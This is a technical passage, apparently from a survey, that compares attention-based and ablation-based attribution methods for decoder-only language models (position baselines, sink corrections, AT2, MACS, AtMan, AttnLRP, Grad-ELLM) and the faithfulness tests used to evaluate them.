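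Now suppose the trained model gives "visualization" 0.17 and "em" 0.01. It has learned to score "visualization" 17 times as high as "em", while the random model scores it only 1.2 times as high. The rank correlation is still 0.8, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which hasn't changed.

The same thing can happen in a long text. If position accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the trained model's scores, the words account for the rest, and the random model has only the positional part, the two maps have a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95. Subtracting the positional part from both leaves the trained map with all its information about the words and the random map with none. A high similarity therefore shows that position dominates the scores. That is still a serious fault for someone reading the unprocessed heat-map, because tokens in the same positions would be dark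 in almost any text.

Trained models do contain such a remainder. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared 67 open models, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. For each token, they averaged the attention it received over all querying positions, weighted it by the length of the vector each head moves from that token, and summed the results across heads. They then removed average differences between 50 relative positions in the text. Because the models tokenise text differently, they compared the scores character by character.

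After this correction, each model's map had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the other models' combined map for the same document, compared with 0.02 for a different document. The agreement rose slightly when Maiorca and colleagues left out punctuation and spaces, so it doesn't come from full stops and other separators that often attract attention. Agreement was similar without the weighting by length, so the attention weights alone contain much of this information.

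Training seems to produce this pattern. Maiorca and colleagues tracked a model's agreement with models from other families over a training run and found it near zero until the model could predict text better than a bigram model, which uses only the preceding token. An early checkpoint has the same architecture and tokeniser as the finished model, so neither can explain the later agreement. This is probably the best available evidence that head-averaged attention in causal models would change under randomisation once the effect of position is removed, but it doesn't show how similar the uncorrected maps would be.

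The corrected attention maps also reflect part of what affects the output. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Maiorca and colleagues compared them with maps of how strongly the model's predictions respond to each token. The average rank correlation over 85 documents was 0.635, or 0.534 without weighting by length. When the two maps came from different documents, it was 0.022.

Yet a map that 67 models share can't reveal much about any one of them. A developer who wants to know why one model made a mistake that the others avoided needs to see where the models differ. Maiorca and colleagues found that even Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism, respond to input tokens in a pattern that agrees with the attention maps about as well as a transformer's does. The maps seem to show mainly which parts of a text matter to any competent language model. They also average over every position in the document,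 so they don't explain why a model predicted a particular next token.

Averaging over heads discards information that is specific to the model. Maiorca and colleagues instead measured each head's share of the total. Within a model, the shares from two halves of the documents had a correlation of 0.99, compared with only 0.37 between models with different architectures. These shares are a good way to identify the model, but they don't show which tokens it used.

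### Controls for position

A randomisation test on a causal transformer needs a position-only baseline, a map based only on each token's place in the text. The position profile under uniform attention is one such baseline, but it isn't enough, because training also creates positional preferences. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that GPT-2's learned position vectors make its heads favour nearby tokens. A map could therefore differ from the position profile and still reflect only position.

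A better baseline is the trained model's average map over many other texts of the same length. Suppose the trained map has a correlation of 0.90 with the random model's map and 0.95 with this average. The high similarity to the random model then probably comes from position, and the researcher should subtract each model's average map from its own map before comparing them again. If the remaining scores still agree, position at least can't be the reason.

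Reordering the tokens tests this more directly. In the example above, the researcher could change the order to "powers", "em", "Data", "visualization". If the scores depend only on position, they will still be 0.60, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.22 from left to right, so the score for "Data" will drop from 0.60 to 0.08. If they depend on the tokens, "Data" will keep its high score in third place. A special start token should stay where it is, since the sink may move with it.

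Shuffled text is unlike anything the model normally sees, so a trained model may attend differently just because the sentence no longer makes sense. Swapping two unrelated paragraphs instead changes the positions but keeps the grammar intact. Attention may also depend on both the content and the order of the words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) cites a study by Eshuijs and colleagues in which decoder-only models gave the most attention to the first highly informative word in a span, wherever in the span it stood.

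Individual heads may pass a test that their average fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gave GPT-2 Small a sequence of 100 random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and scored each head's attention pattern to find induction heads, which attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Random tokens have no meaning or grammar that could guide the head. Under uniform attention, the correct token would receive between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the weight, so a head that places most of its weight there has clearly learned something.

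Even this test needs a control for position. In a sequence of 100 tokens followed by its copy, the right token is always 99 places back, so a head that always attends 99 places back would get a perfect score. Repeating the test with sequences of different lengths would rule this out.

Moving one head's attention pattern between models can show whether the pattern affects the output. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) does this with Pythia checkpoints from before and after the model acquires an ability. The procedure runs the later checkpoint on a text and inserts the attention matrix from one of its heads into the earlier checkpoint, which keeps its own value vectors. It then measures how much the probability of the correct next token changes. This is almost the reverse of randomisation, because it adds a learned pattern to a less trained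 model and leaves that model's parameters unchanged.

Many of the heads with the largest effects were sinks. The study excluded them, along with heads whose attention to the first token increased from every querying position, to focus on patterns that are easier to interpret. So a learned sink can change a model's predictions even though it reveals little about the words in the text.

Information from individual heads can also help predict the effects of ablation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns how much weight to give each head for this purpose and reports results comparable to methods that need far more computation. A position-only baseline would again be useful, because early and late tokens tend to have larger effects anyway.

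Anyone who looks for informative heads should run the same search on a random model. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and some will seem to focus on an interesting word by chance. With a score spread of 1.64, as in the widest model in the first table, the random head that attends most to a chosen word in a 100-token text would put roughly a third of its attention on that word, and on a heat-map it would look like a head that had learned to find it.

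## Corrections to attention-based explanations, and the alternatives

The simplest correction to an attention map divides each score by the position profile, which is the score the same token would get under uniform attention. The trained model's map of "Data visualization empowers" in the previous section gave the four tokens 0.60, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.22. Dividing by the profile for two layers with a half residual share gives

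$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.255},\ \frac{0.10}{0.193},\ \frac{0.08}{0.161},\ \frac{0.22}{0.391}\right)=(2.35,\ 0.52,\ 0.50,\ 0.56).$$

A result of 1 means the token scored what uniform attention would give it. The division corrects the scores at the end of the map. The token "powers" originally scored more than twice as high as "visualization", mostly because the residual connection keeps it in place, but the two now score about the same. The attention sink on "Data" remains because the profile describes a model without sinks.

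The profile must match the map's depth and residual share. In deep models it contains very small numbers, and dividing by them makes the corrected scores unstable. With ten layers and a residual share of one half, the profile's value for "powers" is only 0.009, so a change in the word's uncorrected score from 0.01 to 0.02 moves its corrected score from 1.1 to 2.2.

Dividing by the trained model's average map over other texts of the same length also removes the usual sink. If that average were (0.58, 0.12, 0.10, 0.20), the corrected scores would be (1.03, 0.83, 0.80, 1.10). These scores show only which tokens received more attention than usual for their positions. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that early tokens affect the output more than middle ones on average, and this division hides that effect along with the distortion.

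### Dropping the sink

A common alternative is to delete the sink's score and rescale the others to sum to 1. The example becomes (0.25, 0.20, 0.55), which makes "powers" seem dominant. The position profile without its first entry is similar, at (0.26, 0.22, 0.52), and dividing the scores by it gives (0.97, 0.93, 1.05). After both corrections, the three remaining tokens have almost equal scores, so hardly any of the contrast in the original heat-map came from the words.

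Rescaling can also make an idle head look active. Suppose an idle head gives the sink and two other tokens attention weights of 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002, while a second head gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Rescaling each head and then averaging yields (0.53, 0.47), which ranks the first non-sink token higher. Averaging first and then rescaling yields (0.26, 0.74), because the idle head counts for very little. The second order is better, since a head's weight on the sink shows how little information it moved from other tokens.

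In rollout, if the researcher removes the first token from every layer's matrix before multiplying, the second token can attend only to itself, and the weight collapses onto it instead. Removing the first token after multiplying avoids this, but after ten layers with a strong sink the remaining tokens may share only 0.6 per cent of the total weight. Rescaling then multiplies their scores, and any errors in them, by about 170.

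### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Value-weighted attention deals with sinks without having to identify them. It replaces the attention weight with the length of the vector that the head actually moves:

$$c_{ij}=\big\|a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O\big\|$$

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this measure in 2020. In the earlier example of a sink, the contributions of "The" and "cat" had lengths of 0.18 and 0.40, or 31 and 69 per cent of the total, so "cat" now ranks first. The correction also works for a sink on a full stop or a line break.

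The same measure can replace rollout's fixed residual share. If the vector already at the position of "cat" has length 10, the vector of length 0.18 added from "The" makes up less than 2 per cent of the combined lengths. Rollout with the residual share fixed at half would assign "The" 45 per cent.

Length doesn't capture direction, though, and contributions can cancel out. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (0, 1). The first two are the longest, but they cancel each other. ALTI, a method from 2022, therefore scores each contribution by how close it is to the sum, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers as rollout does. It would give the third token all the credit here. Yet removing only the first token would change the sum to (−3, 1), a larger change than removing the third. Both rankings are defensible, since one measures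 closeness to the sum and the other measures the effect of removing a token.

Neither measure depends on the output to be explained or removes the effect of the causal mask. In a model with random parameters, the value vectors all have about the same length, so weighting by length leaves the position profile almost unchanged. The gain can also be modest in a trained model, as in the comparison by Maiorca and colleagues. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) also point out in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* that researchers designed many such techniques for masked language models like BERT, so evidence from decoder-only models is scarcer.

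### AT2: learning which heads to use

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, keeps the attention weights but learns how much to rely on each head. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* defines the influence of a part of the input as the effect of removing it, and trains AT2 to predict that effect. A part can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. Its score is

$$\tau_s=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,\bar a_s^{(l,h)},$$

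where *ā<sub>s</sub>*<sup>(*l*,*h*)</sup> is the attention that head *h* of layer *l* gives to part *s*, summed over its tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient *θ<sub>lh</sub>* is the only thing AT2 learns about that head.

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 texts and the model's answers to them. It makes 32 altered versions of each text, hiding each token from the model's attention with a probability of one half. For each version, it runs the model, records the probability of the original answer, and adds up the scores of the tokens that remain visible. An optimiser then adjusts the coefficients to maximise the correlation between these sums and the logits of the recorded probabilities. The coefficients start out equal, which amounts to averaging the heads.

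The coefficients can correct a ranking distorted by an attention sink. Suppose one head gives three sentences 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05 of its attention, and another gives them 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05 because the first sentence contains a sink. Averaging the two heads ranks the first sentence highest. Weighting them by coefficients of 1 and 0.1 gives scores of 0.11, 0.31 and 0.06, so the second sentence ranks highest.

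Training requires about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. After that, scoring a new text on Llama-3.1-8B takes less than half the time of one forward pass. The direct alternative, fitting a separate linear model to ablations of each new text, needs at least 32 forward passes to perform similarly.

The study tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model based on Qwen. It measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell after removing the five highest-scoring parts, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 did about as well as the separately fitted models and consistently better than gradients or average attention, which performed especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those from the task itself.

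This comparison somewhat favours AT2 over average attention and gradients, because only AT2 was trained to predict the effects of the same kind of removal that the tests use. A more independent test used AT2 to discard unimportant passages before the model answered questions from HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant. The answers improved, and by more than with average attention or with models fitted to 32 ablations. This is evidence that AT2 is useful, but a method that found the relevant passages without reflecting what the model had used would also have helped.

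AT2 also assumes that the effects of removing several parts add up, so it can't represent two sentences that make each other redundant. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both, and AT2 can't separate out the evidence for the word the model produced. No simple rule seems to identify the useful heads in advance. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread over all the layers of the other two models.

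### MACS: attention that stays strong across layers

MACS is the method of Lan and colleagues that multiplies each token's highest attention weights across the layers. It needs no training, and its formula is

$$C_j=\prod_l\Big(0.8\,\max_h a^{(l,h)}_{nj}+0.2\Big)$$

Here *n* is the predicting position, so MACS uses only one row of each attention matrix. In a 32-layer model, a token with a maximum weight of 0.9 in every layer scores 0.069. If its weight drops to 0 in one layer, the added 0.2 leaves it with a score of 0.015. A token with a maximum weight of 0.5 in every layer scores less than one millionth. Multiplying across layers therefore exaggerates the differences between tokens, so the scores are suitable only for ranking them.

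MACS avoids the causal mask's bias towards early tokens, because it would give every visible token the same score if attention were uniform. It doesn't correct for attention sinks, which receive a large maximum weight in most layers. Lan and colleagues excluded special tokens such as the start token from the scoring, so their results don't show how serious this problem is.

They compared MACS with rollout, AttnLRP, and AtMan. AttnLRP passes the output score backwards through the network, and AtMan turns down attention to one token at a time. The deletion score measures how much more the answer changes after removing the highest-ranked tokens than after removing the lowest-ranked ones.

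| Method | Locating the answer in the text | Deletion score | Tokens generated per second | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 7.46 | 16.1 |
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 | – | – |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 3.04 | 42.6 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 1.66 | 16.3 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 3.49 | 24.1 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 5.69 | 18.0 |

MACS and AttnLRP are practically tied on the deletion score, but MACS uses less memory. Lan and colleagues report the extra memory as a share of each method's own total, which is 11 per cent for MACS and 33 per cent for AttnLRP. Relative to running the model without an explanation, the increases are 12 and 50 per cent.

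The location scores need more caution. For each question, the reported score is the best one from any step of the model's answer, and choosing that step requires knowing where the answer is. AtMan produces a single map for the whole answer, so its score could not benefit from this choice. Taking the maximum over heads also matters less than the design suggests. With the mean instead, MACS still scored 0.570, far above rollout's 0.147. Most of the improvement over rollout probably comes from reading one row per layer instead of multiplying whole matrices.

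The drawback of that choice is that MACS does not trace what the earlier layers mixed into each position. It also does not use the value vectors or the chosen output. It works surprisingly well without them, at least when the task is to find a short answer in a passage of about 170 tokens.

### Removing tokens and measuring the effect

Token ablation doesn't use attention weights at all. If *f*(*x*) is the logit or probability of the output to be explained, the score of token *i* is

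$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where *x*<sub>∖*i*</sub> is the input without that token. LOO stands for "leave one out". The score can be negative, it depends on the chosen output, and it covers every route through the model, including the feed-forward layers and the residual connections. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 1,001 forward passes.

Besides its trouble with redundant tokens, ablation can give the model text unlike anything it has seen. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often this happens with Gemma-2b, a decoder-only model, on short film reviews. They altered the tokens that an attribution method had marked as important and computed the negative log-likelihood of the altered text, which is high for improbable text. They counted a text as out of distribution if this value exceeded the 99th percentile for the original reviews. The table gives the percentages of altered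 reviews that were out of distribution when ablation was the attribution method.

| Replacement for the important tokens | Model fine-tuned on the task | General instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 32.8 |
| A token for unknown words | 1.8 | 97.3 |
| A mask token | 0.5 | 93.3 |
| The same tokens, hidden from attention | 0.1 | 62.6 |
| New wording from a second language model | 1.3 | 1.6 |

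In the instruction-tuned model, most kinds of ablation may partly measure how the model reacts to strange text. This problem also affects AT2, which learns from ablations that hide tokens from attention. But these percentages come from altering several tokens at once, and removing a single word usually does less damage.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore used a second language model to rewrite the important words fluently, aiming to change the first model's answer. The less text that had to be replaced, the better the attribution method. They began with 10 per cent of the tokens and stopped at 50 per cent. For the fine-tuned model on the film reviews, ablation required replacing an average of 35.5 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for random scores. The length of the gradient did slightly better at 33.5 per cent, while Integrated Gradients, at 45.7 per cent, was no better than chance.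 On news articles with four possible labels, all the methods were within about two percentage points of random scores, so a method's success on one task is little evidence that it will succeed on another.

### AtMan: turning attention down

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) makes a gentler change than ablation. It leaves the input as it is and multiplies all the attention scores for one token by 0.1, in every layer and head, before the softmax. The token's attribution is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the output's probability. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the continuation "fries" originally had a cross-entropy of 1.72, or a probability of about 0.18. Of all the words in the prompt, "burgers" got the highest score, 14.2.

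AtMan needs no gradients, so it takes hardly more memory than an ordinary forward pass. It needs one pass for every token, but these passes can run in parallel. To deal with redundancy, it can also suppress all tokens whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the chosen token. This handles repeated words and neighbouring image patches of the same object, but it could miss two differently worded sentences with the same content.

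Multiplying a score before the softmax can reverse the intended change. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but the effect of multiplying one also depends on their absolute level. In the following example, AtMan tries to suppress the first of two tokens.

| Scores before | Weight of the first token before | Scores after | Weight of the first token after |
|---|---|---|---|
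| 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.2, 0 | 0.55 |
| 5, 3 | 0.88 | 0.5, 3 | 0.08 |
| −1, −3 | 0.88 | −0.1, −3 | 0.95 |

The model attends in the same way in all three cases, yet the "suppression" is weak in the first, is strong in the second and becomes an amplification in the third. Adding the logarithm of the factor to the score would avoid this. Deiseroth and colleagues tried that version and found it slightly better without the similarity rule and slightly worse with it.

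The evidence for AtMan is mixed. On questions about short passages, using the decoder-only model GPT-J, AtMan located the answer with an average precision of 73.7 per cent, compared with 72.7 for a method that combines gradients with relevance propagation and 49.5 for Integrated Gradients. In the later comparison on Llama 3.1-8B, AtMan located answers much less well than AttnLRP or MACS, and its deletion score was below rollout's. Both studies compared maps with answer passages marked by people, but they used different models and scoring, and Lan and colleagues adapted the AtMan code to Llama themselves.

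Deiseroth and colleagues also tried rollout, and their paper is one of the few to report directly on it failing in a causal model. They used MAGMA, which places an image's patches before the text and processes both with a decoder. Rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches. Its average precision was 43.6 per cent, compared with 65.5 for AtMan, and on the text questions it was 23.1. Removing the last patch raised the scores but erased any explanation for that part of the image.

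They suggest that the causal mask may be responsible. The position profile predicts a concentration on the first tokens, so the mask's routing alone doesn't explain this result. MAGMA may have learned to collect information at the end of the image, because only the last patch can attend to all the others. In that case the artefact would come from both the mask and training, and dividing by the position profile would not remove it.

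### AttnLRP: passing the output score back

AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers. At each layer, LRP gives every input a share in proportion to its contribution. Attention complicates this because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the values. Let *o<sub>ip</sub>* be entry *p* of a head's weighted sum at position *i*, and *R<sub>ip</sub>* the relevance that has reached it. The share that passes through token *j* is

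$$R_{ip}\,\frac{a_{ij}v_{jp}}{o_{ip}},\qquad o_{ip}=\sum_j a_{ij}v_{jp}.$$

If the value vectors in the earlier example had only one entry each, "The" would get 0.18/0.58 and "cat" 0.40/0.58, the same 31 and 69 per cent as before. An older method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and assigns the whole share to the value. AttnLRP assigns half to the value and half to the attention weight, then passes the attention weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. In principle, AttnLRP therefore also credits a token for influencing where a head attends, which CP-LRP does not.

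The equal split makes the explanation depend on the order of calculation, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 and then the result by 4, the final 24 splits into 12 for the 4 and 12 for the pair, so the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. This violates implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. By contrast, setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the product by 24 in either order.

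The same study trained small attention networks without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Without a softmax, a network can multiply the queries, keys and values in either order and get the same output. The AttnLRP maps for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither map agreed with token ablation (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both orders, but its correlation with ablation was −0.37, so implementation invariance alone doesn't make an explanation good.

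In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this reordering. The proof therefore shows a flaw in AttnLRP's rule, but not how large the error is in a language model. The rule for the softmax may matter more in practice. It relies on a linear approximation around the observed scores, which can be poor when removing a token would change the scores a lot. You et al. compared the methods on BERT models that classify film reviews. The last two columns show how well a ranking separates important from unimportant tokens as tokens are progressively removed.

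| Method | Correlation with ablation, SST | Correlation with ablation, IMDB | Deletion test, SST | Deletion test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ablation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On the short SST sentences, skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement with ablation, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, it made almost no difference. Ablation itself did worst of the three non-rollout methods in both deletion tests, and by a wide margin on IMDB. Removing one token at a time probably misses evidence that a long review repeats. A low correlation with ablation is therefore weaker evidence against AttnLRP than it first appears.

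The results on Llama 3.1-8B are more relevant here than those on BERT, which has no causal mask. On Llama, AttnLRP had the best deletion score by a small margin. AttnLRP needs a backward pass and special rules for each kind of layer, but it follows the computation from the chosen output to the input tokens, which no correction of the attention weights does.

### Grad-ELLM and a fault in the scoring

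Like gradient-weighted rollout, Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients, but it multiplies no matrices across layers. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compute the following score in each layer and combine the layers they select:

$$H_j=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_j\,v_{jc}\Big)$$

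Here *y* is the logit of the next token, *o* is the attention output at the predicting position, and *c* indexes the entries of *o*. If *λ<sub>j</sub>* were the attention weight, this would be attention times gradient with negative totals set to zero. Grad-ELLM instead sets *λ<sub>j</sub>* by rescaling the pre-softmax attention scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. For scores of 6, 3 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, while Grad-ELLM uses 1, 0.5 and 0. This spreads the map over more tokens and makes a sink less dominant, but relative to the first token, the second counts ten times as much as it did in the model.

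The more valuable part of the study concerns the tests researchers use to compare such methods. Two measures of faithfulness remove input tokens at random, using each token's attribution score as a probability. The first keeps each token with that probability, and a method does better if the output stays similar. In the second, the score is the probability of removing the token, and a method does better if the output changes. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text under the first measure, so it does better whether or not it ranks the tokens well. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the first measure gave these results.

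| Method | Faithfulness score | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.052 | 17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |

Random scores beat every established method in the comparison. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same share of tokens on average. For example, a method that scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keeps half of them on average. Raising the scores to the power 2.75 gives about 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002, which keeps 30 per cent and leaves the order unchanged. They then average the results over shares from 5 to 95 per cent.

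With this correction, Grad-ELLM had the best average on the second measure in both models tested, Llama and Mistral. In one model the lead was small, at 0.520 against 0.517 for the next method and 0.499 for random scores. In the other the lead was larger, at 0.919 against 0.768 for raw attention, but it came from one dataset with unusually large values. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM scored 0.550 and raw attention scored 0.567. On the first measure, raw attention did slightly better than Grad-ELLM in both models. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text remained, which suggests that no current method reliably finds a small set of sufficient tokens.

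### The methods compared

The table compares the methods for an input of *n* tokens. None of the works discussed in this section appears to report a parameter randomisation test on a decoder-only model, so the last column records no evidence either way for any method.

| Method | What it reads | Cost of an explanation | Depends on the chosen output | Randomisation test on a decoder-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
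| Profile division, sink removal | Attention weights | Almost none | No | None known |
| Value-weighted attention, ALTI | Attention weights and the vectors the heads move | Small | No | None known |
| AT2 | Attention weights of every head | Under half a forward pass, after about 64,000 for training | Partly | None known |
| MACS | Highest attention weight in each layer | About a quarter less generation speed | No | None known |
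| Token ablation | Output without one token | *n* extra forward passes | Yes | None known |
| AtMan | Output with less attention to one token | *n* extra forward passes | Yes | None known |
| AttnLRP | Activations in every layer | One backward pass | Yes | None known |
| Grad-ELLM | Attention scores, values and gradients | One backward pass per generated token | Yes | None known |

The test would need a different design for some of these methods. AT2 has learned coefficients, which a researcher could either keep or relearn after randomising the model. If the researcher keeps them, a changed map shows only that the attention of the selected heads has changed. Relearning them tests the whole procedure but requires another 64,000 forward passes.

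For token ablation and AtMan, researchers should first subtract each model's average score at every position, because even faithful maps of a random and a trained decoder would share part of their positional pattern.
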